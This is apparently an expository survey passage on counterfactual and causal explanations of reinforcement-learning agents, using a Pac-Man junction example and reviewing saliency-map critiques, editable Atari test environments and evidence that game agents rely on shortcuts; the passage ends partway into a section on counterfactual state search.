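# Counterfactual and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents

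## Agents, causes and "what if" questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Researchers have used it to build programs that play board games and video games, and they are developing it for driving, robotics and medical treatment plans. In most current systems a neural network picks the actions, and nobody can tell why it picked one by reading its weights. Research that tries to explain these choices is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

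Some of these methods use "what if" questions, such as what would have made the agent act differently or what another action would have led to. A counterfactual explanation describes an altered situation in which the agent would have chosen differently. Such explanations are common for programs that classify things but still rare for agents. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them to agents only in simplified settings such as gridworlds (small mazes drawn on a grid) and Atari video games.

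### A Pac-Man agent at a junction

In the arcade game Pac-Man, a player steers a character through a maze to eat pills and avoid ghosts. Suppose an agent is playing and comes to a junction. A pill lies three cells to the right, with a ghost in between, and the agent turns left.

The state is where the character, the ghosts and the remaining pills are at that moment. The action is the move, and the reward is the number the agent receives after it. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one action per state, or give each action a probability. The standard formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \mu_0, \gamma)$ of states, actions, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state, rewards $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$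 between 0 and 1.

The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

Chance affects what happens after a move, so the return from a single game is a poor measure of how good the move was. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on.

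Suppose the pill is worth 10, an ordinary dot 1, and a lost life −50, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and only the next three moves count. Two dots lie to the left, so $Q(s,\text{left}) = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. If the agent goes right, there is a 70% chance that the ghost catches the character on the second move, whatever the agent then does, and a 30% chance that the ghost wanders into a side passage and the agent reaches the pill on the third move. Then $Q(s,\text{right}) = 0.7 \times 0.9 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 0.81 \times 10$, or about −29. Without the ghost, going right would be worth 8.1. A well-trained agent should therefore turn left here and right when the corridor is empty.

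The action-value also obeys a recursive equation, one of the Bellman equations:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

The game's rules, $P$ and $R$, settle what the move $a$ itself brings. The policy enters only through the moves that come after it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

To give "what if" an exact meaning, researchers borrow the structural causal model from the study of cause and effect. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four parts: the variables of interest, a set of background variables that stand for chance and everything else outside the model, an equation that computes each variable of interest from its direct causes and its background noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal diagram.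 For the junction, three variables are enough:

**ghost's position → turn → life lost**, with a second arrow straight from **ghost's position → life lost**.

The arrow into "turn" is the policy, and both arrows into "life lost" belong to the game. The same translation works for any Markov decision process because, as Deng and colleagues explain, any random transition can be rewritten as a fixed function with an independent noise term as an extra input.

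An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. For example, $do(\text{turn} = \text{right})$ makes the character turn right regardless of the ghost. This removes the arrow from the ghost to the turn but keeps both arrows into the lost life.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes these as seeing, doing and imagining. We can ask a question about the junction at each level.

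Association, or seeing, concerns how often events occur together, such as how often the agent loses a life when it turns right, $P(\text{life lost} \mid \text{right})$. A log of past games might contain a thousand right turns at this junction with almost no lives lost. That would not show that turning right is safe, because the agent may have turned right only when no ghost was near. The ghost's position would then have affected both the choice and the outcome.

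Intervention, or doing, concerns what happens if somebody forces the move, written $P(\text{life lost} \mid do(\text{right}))$. With the ghost in the corridor, this probability is 70%, but we cannot estimate it from the log if the agent never went right in that state.

A counterfactual, or imagining, concerns how a particular game, already played, would have gone if something in it had been different. For example, if the agent went left and survived, would it have lost a life by going right? Forcing the agent right usually ends badly. But suppose the recording shows that the ghost wandered off into the side passage, and suppose the ghost's moves don't depend on the character's. Then the agent would have survived and eaten the pill, because what we learn about chance events from the recording also holds in the imagined game.

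Deng and colleagues cite a theorem that being able to answer questions at one level almost never guarantees being able to answer those at higher levels. Extra assumptions can make some higher-level questions answerable. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proves that action-values computed from observation, from intervention and from "what if" reasoning are equal under a condition called action sufficiency, which means that seeing what an agent did gives no further information about rewards or next states. The log of right turns breaks this condition if it omits the ghosts' positions, because a right turn is then evidence that no ghost was near.

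### Changing the state or changing the action

One can run two experiments at the junction. The first is to delete the ghost and see what the agent does in the altered state. If it now goes right, the ghost's presence made the difference to its choice. The second is to keep the ghost, force the agent to go right and let the game continue, in which case the agent probably loses a life.

Deleting the ghost tests the policy. The experimenter feeds the altered state to the network and reads off the action, with no need to play any further moves. The action may reveal a flaw that the experimenter could not have inferred from the danger of ghosts. If the agent learned to turn left at this spot regardless of what lies to the right, it will also turn left when the corridor is empty, and get 1.9 points instead of 8.1.

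Forcing an agent to turn right mostly tests its environment. The agent that avoids the ghost and the agent that always turns left both run into the ghost if forced right. Their policies affect only what they do next. In a maze with more room, an agent that turned back immediately might escape when another would not. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) uses this kind of comparison to define the causal effect of an action as the difference between the expected return with that action and the expected return with alternatives drawn at random.

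These two experiments are easy to confuse. Forcing the agent to turn right establishes only that the right was dangerous, which is not enough to support the claim that "the agent turned left because it would have lost a life on the right". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a justification, which explains why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the system reached it. The always-left agent's turn at this junction is justified, even though the ghost played no part in its decision.

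### Why people ask for contrasts

Miller surveyed work on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found that people seldom want a full explanation of an event. They want to know why P happened rather than Q. Miller considered this finding more important than most others for anyone building explainable systems. P is called the fact, and Q, which the questioner often leaves unspoken, is the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either.

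Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, argues that a contrast makes explaining easier, because the explainer need only find what differs between the two cases and can leave out every cause they share. An answer to "why left rather than right?" at the junction can mention the ghost and skip the layout of the maze. Lipton also held that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories. Two actions available in the same state meet this requirement because their histories are identical up to the moment of choice.

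The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, deny that every why-question has an implied foil. They hold that people also ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity, and that answering these requires an unbroken causal account. Their objection seems right, but it matters little here. People who question an agent's move have usually expected another one, and Van Bouwel and Weber themselves say that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them.

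The harder practical problem is finding out which foil the questioner has in mind. Reading "why left?" as "why left rather than not left?" does not help, because a full answer would have to list all the causes of the left turn. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), which compares how people and language models fill in a missing foil, reports no earlier work on how well the two agree. The foil is easier to identify for agents because the game allows only a few other moves, but the questioner may have had a longer plan in mind, such as waiting for the ghost to leave.

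Miller also distinguishes two uses of "counterfactual", one for an imagined absence of the cause and one for an imagined different outcome. At the junction, the empty corridor is a counterfactual cause and the right turn is a foil. This distinction matches the one between changing the state and changing the action. Some of the confusion in the literature arises because "counterfactual" can mean either.

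### From loan applicants to agents

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning largely through a legal debate. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what a person could usefully learn about an automated decision under the European Union's data protection law. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns something about the decision, gains grounds to contest it and knows what to aim for next time, without seeing inside the model.

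Their general form is a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score had those variables had other values and everything else stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. To find it, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model $f$ fixed and search over inputs $x'$ near the original $x$ for one that gives the wanted output $y'$:

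$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. They raise the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough. Their preferred distance adds up the changes to all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. Minimising this distance tends to leave most features unchanged.

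Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam marks. One student's slightly above-average prediction would have been average if their exam mark had been 34 instead of 39. For the two Black students in the table, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. For the three white students, race stayed the same, but they warn that this does not show those predictions were independent of race, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on. Likewise, if deleting the ghost at the junction changes which way the agent turns, the turn depends on the ghost, but it may also depend on the pill or the colour of the walls.

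These statements also do not describe how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare them to statements about a person's beliefs. If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, it is true that they would not have done so had the stranger been born in another month, even if astrology is false. The method therefore needs no causal model of the world. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) nonetheless places counterfactual explanations on Pearl's third level. A deterministic model does not need that level, because anyone can run it again on an altered input without reconstructing past random events.

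The same template applies to an agent if "variables" is replaced with "features of the state" and "score" with "action". Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the fit is poor, mainly because actions come in sequences. A classifier treats each loan application separately, whereas an agent's current state depends on its earlier actions, and it may be acting for a reward many moves away. They illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, past patches of ice that occasionally bring a large penalty. An explanation of why the agent went right could cite the blue key it collected earlier, the blue lock far ahead, or its preference for a fast route over a safe one.

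A policy that maps the current state to an action uses no other information, so the blue key must be part of the state if it affects the choice. Gajcin and Dusparic's conclusion that the current state alone cannot fully explain an action is therefore too strong if taken literally. But a list of state features may not explain why those features matter. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* lists five factors that can influence a decision: perception, goals, disposition, events and expectations. Altering state features covers perception, an approach that suits deterministic tasks with a single goal and a single objective.

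The same sequence of actions can also end in different ways by chance, so one replay after a forced right turn shows little about the turn's effect. A fair comparison needs either many replays or a way of holding the random events fixed. Methods built for classifiers often use the labelled training set to judge whether an altered input is realistic. An agent has no such set, only the states it visits, and these change with its policy. Finally, a person watching Pac-Man cannot remove a ghost in the way that the applicant can try to earn more, so the explanation has to be useful by helping that person understand or predict the agent.

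### What an explanation can be about

An explanation of the left turn can concern the world, the agent's input-output behaviour or its internal computation. Saulières instead sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. Methods in each of these groups can concern the world, the agent's behaviour or its computation.

A claim about the world might be that an agent who takes the corridor on the right loses a life seven times in ten. The evidence comes from the game's rules or from running the game, and the claim holds for any agent in that position.

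A claim about input-output behaviour might be that the agent turns left when the ghost is present and right when it is absent. Running the policy on both states tests the claim. This requires access to the network's outputs but not its weights, so it works on any kind of agent. Wachter and colleagues had this kind of claim in mind when they contrasted dependence on external facts with a model's internal logic.

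A claim about internal computation might be that certain units in the network encode the distance to the ghost and that their activity pushes the output towards "left". Testing this requires changing the activity of those units while the screen stays the same, and seeing whether the turn changes. Deleting the ghost from the screen is not enough, because two networks can output the same move in every state the game can produce even if one computes distances to ghosts and the other matches the screen against memorised patterns.

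## Test environments, and what editing a game reveals about an agent

To delete the ghost at the junction, an experimenter has to change the game's record of where the ghost is. Painting over the ghost on the screen only hides it, since the game would keep moving the ghost and the player could still lose a life to it. The most popular test environment was built for playing games rather than editing them, so the choice of environment often determines which explanations researchers can check.

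### What each environment lets an experimenter change

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) has been the most widely used test bed for over a decade. It runs the original Atari 2600 games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Experimenters usually shrink the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and give the agent the latest four frames at once, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The console's memory holds the objects' positions, but its cells are unlabelled, and the games' source code is not public.

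In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) objected that claims about agents' strategies could not be tested in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Researchers had reported, for example, that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. Testing this means giving the agent a wall with an almost finished tunnel and resuming play from there, which ALE did not support. Toybox reimplements Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game much like Pac-Man, so that an experimenter can pause a game at any moment, export its state, edit it and resume.

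The drawback is that Toybox only imitates the original games. To check how closely it matches them, Tosch and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms and ten random seeds each, and found that their scores and rankings were broadly similar to those in ALE. Space Invaders was the exception, because Toybox has only its first level.

Two other tools keep the original games. OCAtari reads each object's position, colour and visibility from the memory cells that hold them, so it can supply a list of objects alongside the screen. HackAtari overwrites those cells while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten cells to zero paints every car black. Some edits take more investigation. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's paddle position in two cells, and changing one of them has no effect (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, *HackAtari*, 2024).

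HackAtari can change only what is stored in memory, so it cannot move the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo, for example. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games in code that users can change. Training is also much faster, taking under an hour for 100 million steps on one graphics processor. However, small differences between the original and rewritten games are enough to stop a policy trained in one version from working in the other. Findings from JAXtari therefore may not apply to agents trained on the original games.

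Gridworlds are small enough for a computer to list every state. Researchers can therefore check all of them to find the nearest state in which the agent acts differently, and compare it with the state a faster method proposes. They can also determine whether the altered state is reachable from the actual one through moves the game allows.

Control tasks from the Gym library describe the state with a few named numbers. Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has four numbers and two actions, and Lunar Lander has eight numbers and four actions. The size of a change is easy to interpret, but some combinations of values are impossible, such as a lander high in the air with a leg on the ground.

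StarCraft II and MicroRTS are strategy games in which a player commands many units at once and the benefit of a decision may appear only much later. StarCraft II also hides most of the map. MicroRTS is a simpler game of this kind, made for research and played on a small grid. Both games suit questions about an agent's plans, but they have too many states to list.

| Environment | What the agent receives | What an experimenter can change | What this makes measurable |
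|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | Four stacked frames | Pixels and actions | Scores, and sensitivity to pixels |
| Toybox | Four stacked frames | The full state of three games | Behaviour from any chosen state |
| OCAtari and HackAtari | Frames or object lists | Whatever is in the console's memory, and the reward | The effect of a changed object or rule on the score |
| JAXtari | Frames or object lists | State, rules, graphics and reward | The same, with quick retraining |
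| Gridworlds | The contents of the grid | Everything | Exact nearest counterfactual states and exact reachability |
| Gym control tasks | A few named numbers | Those numbers | The smallest change that alters the action |
| StarCraft II and MicroRTS | Maps and lists of units | Maps, units and scenarios | Explanations of long plans with many units |

### Planted differences

Editing a game shows what an agent does in the edited state, but it does not provide a correct explanation against which to grade an explanation method. To get one, researchers deliberately build a flaw or goal into a test agent, then check whether the method's output points to it. Later experiments use a flawed Space Invaders agent and three Pac-Man agents with different goals.

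An experimenter can plant a flaw by removing something from the agent's input. An agent that never receives the ghosts' positions cannot respond to them, so any explanation that cites a ghost is wrong. The experimenter can also plant a goal by changing the reward. Delfosse and colleagues used HackAtari to reward an agent in the submarine game Seaquest for rescuing divers instead of shooting enemies.

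Changing the reward is less reliable, because an agent can earn a reward without learning the intended goal. The HackAtari paper cites CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of reaching the coin. An experimenter who plants a goal should therefore use an edited game to confirm that the agent learned it before grading any explanations. Planted flaws are usually large and isolated, so a method that finds them may still miss the smaller, more interconnected faults that ordinary training produces.

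### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced *XRL-Bench* as a common test for explanation methods. Of its six environments, Breakout and Pong supply images, while Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty supply named numbers. The basketball game is by far the largest of these four, with 520 numbers and 52 actions.

XRL-Bench evaluates seven explainers, each of which gives every input feature a number for its importance to the agent's action. It does not score counterfactual methods, which it mentions only as related work. Four of its five metrics measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the agent does. Two of these replace features with a reference value such as zero and check whether the agent's action changes. The other two perturb features and measure how far the network's output moves. If the explainer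 ranked the features correctly, changing the important ones should have a large effect and changing the unimportant ones a small effect. The fifth metric checks whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly.

None of this can grade an altered state, because an altered state is not a ranking of features. Grading one would require measuring its validity (whether the agent chooses the other action there), its distance from the original state and its reachability.

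Replacing a feature with zero is also a questionable way to remove it. In Cart Pole, a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so masking the angle gives the agent the reading for a balanced pole, and the agent may act differently for that reason. Xiong and colleagues' own explainer, TabularSHAP, fits a set of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and then explains the trees, so its explanations can be no more faithful than the trees' imitation of the agent.

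### Forty-six claims from saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that shows which parts of the input the agent's output is sensitive to. A common way to make one is to blur each part of the screen in turn and record how much the network's output changes. People then look at the bright regions and come up with an explanation for the agent's behavior.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching the games, the researchers first thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency map, where almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise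 series of moves. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on interpreting a saliency map rather than on an experiment.

For *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers to see how often researchers test their interpretations of saliency maps. They found 46 claims based on the maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated a salient region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three had any further experimental support. For one, the researchers behind it ran the agent several more times. For the other two, they altered the picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, they added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised the route.

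Some of the other claims could not be tested even in principle. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this.

Atrey and colleagues proposed a template that forces a claim to say what it predicts:

{set of concepts $X$} is salient $\Rightarrow$ the agent has learned {representation $R$}, resulting in {behaviour $B$}.

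In the tunnel story, the salience of the bricks is then taken to show that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to manoeuvre the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. If this is right, moving the tunnel should move the salient region with it. An experimenter can use the template to work out what to edit and what to look for, though it does not make a claim true.

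They also sorted edits into three kinds. A distortion changes the pixels without changing the game's state, such as blurring the patch of screen around the ghost at the junction. Most saliency methods work this way, but the game could never draw a blurred ghost, so the network's response to one may mean little. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but leaves the concept under study intact. For example, reflecting the whole maze from left to right keeps the ghost between the character and the pill. A fat-hand intervention changes the concept under study along with other things that matter. If the experimenter tests the effect of the ghost by teleporting the character to another corridor, the distance to every pill changes too.

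Deleting the ghost doesn't fit well into this scheme. It changes the concept under study, but deliberately and with few side effects. It is still the most useful kind of edit for explaining a choice, because it tests whether the ghost affected that choice.

### Three case studies

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three hypotheses about agents playing Breakout and Amidar. They repeated each test with three types of saliency map.

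In Breakout, shifting the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included, made the tunnel less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the original pattern. The salience therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

This refutes the general claim that tunnels are salient in themselves. The experiment measured salience, so it does not directly test whether the agent aims at tunnels. Tosch and colleagues had tested that with a different agent. For each brick in turn, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion, and timed how long the agent took to hit the last brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish them about equally fast on both sides of the screen. This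 agent cleared one central column very quickly, and a neighbouring column and some bricks at the upper left a little more slowly. It took about equally long over everything else. The agent was sending the ball to the same few places however the bricks were arranged. Together, the two experiments suggest that the tunnel explanation is wrong for agents of this kind.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. This may be because the game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to determine its next move. Atrey and colleagues edited the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They repeated each edit 50 times and followed play for 1,000 steps.

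All four edits lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score hardly changed. For saliency maps that mask whole objects, the step-by-step changes in reward and salience, relative to an unedited game, had correlations ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for under 8% of the variation, so the maps were almost no help in predicting which edit would lower the reward most.

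The paper's text describes these correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one edit, but its table shows that only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. This does not change the conclusion much, because over a thousand steps even a weak correlation can pass a significance test. The map was right that the score was salient, since changing it did change how the agent played, but it could not show how the agent used the score.

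In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the slopes relating salience to distance were between −0.008 and 0.004 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer to the player and further away, the slopes were between −0.033 and 0.013, and none of these was distinguishable from zero. The impression that nearby enemies were more salient was an illusion, at least for object-based maps.

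For maps based on blurring, the paper reports no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience, but its table gives correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 in the recorded frames, so nearer enemies did tend to be more salient. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, only one of the five enemies showed a clear effect. The correlation in recorded play may therefore come from something else that varied with distance, such as the enemies' usual positions on the board.

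Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments support this conclusion, although they used only two games and one training algorithm.

### Agents that memorised the board

Tosch and colleagues found that the enemies in the original Amidar game travel in fixed loops, so an agent can survive by learning their timing, without responding to nearby enemies. They tested this by giving the enemies new movement rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight, and by starting them close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first because it used its jumps early to get past the enemies. When the researchers took the jumps away, the agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops it had trained on.

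Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already found how narrow such learning can be, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the game Amidar, the player must fill in every segment of the board by walking along it. The researchers started a trained agent from the usual position but with one segment already filled in. This put the agent closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

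Witty and colleagues divided states into three groups according to how far they are from an agent's experience. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those it does not reach but some other policy could. Unreachable states, such as the board with one segment filled in at the outset, make sense under the rules, but no sequence of moves from the start leads to them.

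The off-policy states came from having the agent take over a game from a person or a different agent, or start after 10 or 20 random moves. The unreachable states came from removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment to the board, filling in one to four segments, or moving the player's starting position. Filling in segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. The agent often stood still, and some games ended before it had crossed a single segment.

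Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each kind of altered board to check whether the boards were simply harder. These agents reached 77% of the normal reward on boards with filled segments and 90% with new starting positions, so the network could learn a good policy for these boards. The comparison was less helpful for boards with fewer enemies, where even the specially trained agent reached only 14%.

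Some changes to training made the agents less brittle. Beginning each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled their reward on the altered boards, but training them for longer made them slightly worse.

### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is almost always level with the ball. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents learn this shortcut. Saliency maps had not revealed it because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

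HackAtari tests for the shortcut with a "lazy" opponent that stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that follows the ball should be unaffected. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. In Delfosse and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on the normal game averaged 16.0 on that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent averaged 18.1 against it, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

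In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six training algorithms. Agents trained with five of them went from winning to losing, and for four of those five the score fell by more than 30 points. With the sixth, IMPALA, the score fell only from 9 to 6. The shortcut is therefore common among Pong agents but not inevitable. It is unclear whether the algorithm or the network made the difference, because IMPALA also uses a more complex network than most of the others.

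### Altered Atari games in 2025 and 2026

Blüml and colleagues studied 17 games, including Pong. They took agents trained on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and tested them without further training on about 30 altered versions. Most alterations made the game easier or changed only its appearance. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games they were tested on. The table gives typical scores for agents trained with three common algorithms, DQN, PPO and IMPALA.

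| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
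| Ms. Pac-Man, a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Scores in different games are not comparable, so Blüml and colleagues also computed a relative change. With $M$ for the agent's score and $R$ for the score of a player who moves at random, it is

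$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 takes it from 38 points above random to 5, a change of −87%. A change of −100% would mean the agent was no better than random. IMPALA's agents, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half their performance in 10 of 15 games.

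Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels coped better. Colour changes had little effect on them, and agents whose policy is a decision tree over such lists lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops, and an agent that receives a list of objects can still rely on the wrong one.

Blüml and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. I think this is well supported for Pong, because the alteration breaks one specific correlation and leaves the rest of the game alone, but not for Kangaroo. The player in Kangaroo is supposed to reach her joey at the top of the screen but also earns points by punching monkeys, and an agent that has learned to collect points from monkeys has nothing to do once they are gone. In the 2024 experiments, even agents trained from scratch on the safe version of Kangaroo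 scored zero, presumably because without monkeys to punch they never came across a reward to learn from. The zeros show that the agents never learned to climb to the joey, but they are not evidence of a misleading cue. Not every simplification lowered scores, either. Holding the flying enemies still in Star Gunner raised DQN's score about fourfold and IMPALA's more than fivefold.

The newest results are similar. With JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 games and tested them on a wider range of alterations. Performance mostly fell and rarely improved. Other researchers now routinely test agents on altered games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and evaluated them on HackAtari versions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Breakout agents on perturbed games after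 every million training steps, which can show when in training a weakness appears.

### When the edited state is unfamiliar

A serious objection to all of these experiments is that the agent may act differently after an edit because the new state is unlike any it trained on, and not because the edited feature was its reason for acting. A network's output is only well tuned for inputs like those in its training. If our Pac-Man game always has four ghosts, deleting one creates a screen the agent has never seen. If the agent then turns right, we might conclude that the ghost had been keeping it out of the corridor, even though any equally unfamiliar screen would have had the same effect.

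Witty and colleagues found some support for this objection. They measured how far altered boards were from the agent's training states by comparing activity in the last layer of the network. The agent played worse on boards that were further from the training states. It also overestimated the reward it would collect from unfamiliar positions. Something similar could explain the result of the Amidar score experiment, in which the edited display showed numbers that had never appeared with those board positions.

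But agents do not always fail in unfamiliar states. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles, most of which the agent had not met in training. It coped with nearly all of them, struggling only with horizontal launches, where the ball can never reach a brick, and some vertical ones. Unfamiliarity alone also cannot explain how agents responded to colour changes in Breakout. The DQN and PPO agents played as before when all the bricks were red, but their performance collapsed when the paddle and ball were red, even though recolouring the bricks alters far more of the screen.

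How much the objection matters depends on the claim. The claim that the agent would turn right if this ghost were absent is about input-output behaviour, so running the policy on the edited state settles it, however strange the state is. Unreachable states are also a fair test of whether an agent has mastered a game, and Witty and colleagues chose them because an agent cannot have memorised the right answers. The objection matters when someone infers from a changed action that the agent normally acts on the edited feature. Most explanations rely on this inference, often without stating it.

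An experimenter can make this inference safer in several ways. The simplest is to prefer edits that the game could have produced itself, such as sending the ghost down another corridor instead of deleting it. Another is to make a control edit that is just as unusual but leaves the feature alone, as with the red bricks in Breakout. The experimenter can also predict the direction of the change. If a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, then moving that paddle up should make the agent's paddle go up. If the edit merely confused the agent, there would be no reason to expect movement in that direction. The lazy-opponent test records only the final score, so it shows that the opponent's movements matter to the agent but is weaker evidence that the agent copies them.

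Retraining on the altered game can test whether the alteration made the game harder, but it cannot show that the altered states were familiar to the original agent.

### Small games and larger tasks

Nearly everything above comes from arcade games, many of them predictable. Memorising moves is a good strategy in a game that unfolds the same way every time, and unsurprisingly, agents in Amidar do it. Experimenters can add randomness. In the 2025 study, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The Pong shortcut persisted because the opponent's paddle stays close to the ball's height whether or not the agent's moves are reliable.

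It is unclear how far these findings carry over to larger tasks. More varied experience may leave agents less room to memorise, as Witty and colleagues' results with random starts suggest. But a larger task also contains more accidental correlations that an agent could exploit, and fewer of them will be as easy to spot as a paddle that follows a ball. Blüml and colleagues caution that results from such stylised games may not transfer to more realistic settings.

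Some small games are also poor tests. Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields in Space Invaders to see whether the agent would shelter under the remaining one. The agent did not change where it spent its time. But they found that random moves score fairly well in their version of the game, so an agent has little need for shelter. An explanation method that found no role for the shields might be right about this agent, and we would learn little from the experiment about how the method performs where cover matters.

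## Searching for a nearby state in which the agent acts differently

Deleting the ghost at the junction is a good experiment if the experimenter already suspects the ghost. A search method doesn't need a suspect. It takes the actual state $s$ and an alternative action $a'$ that somebody expected, and looks for the counterfactual state $s'$ that differs least from $s$:

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

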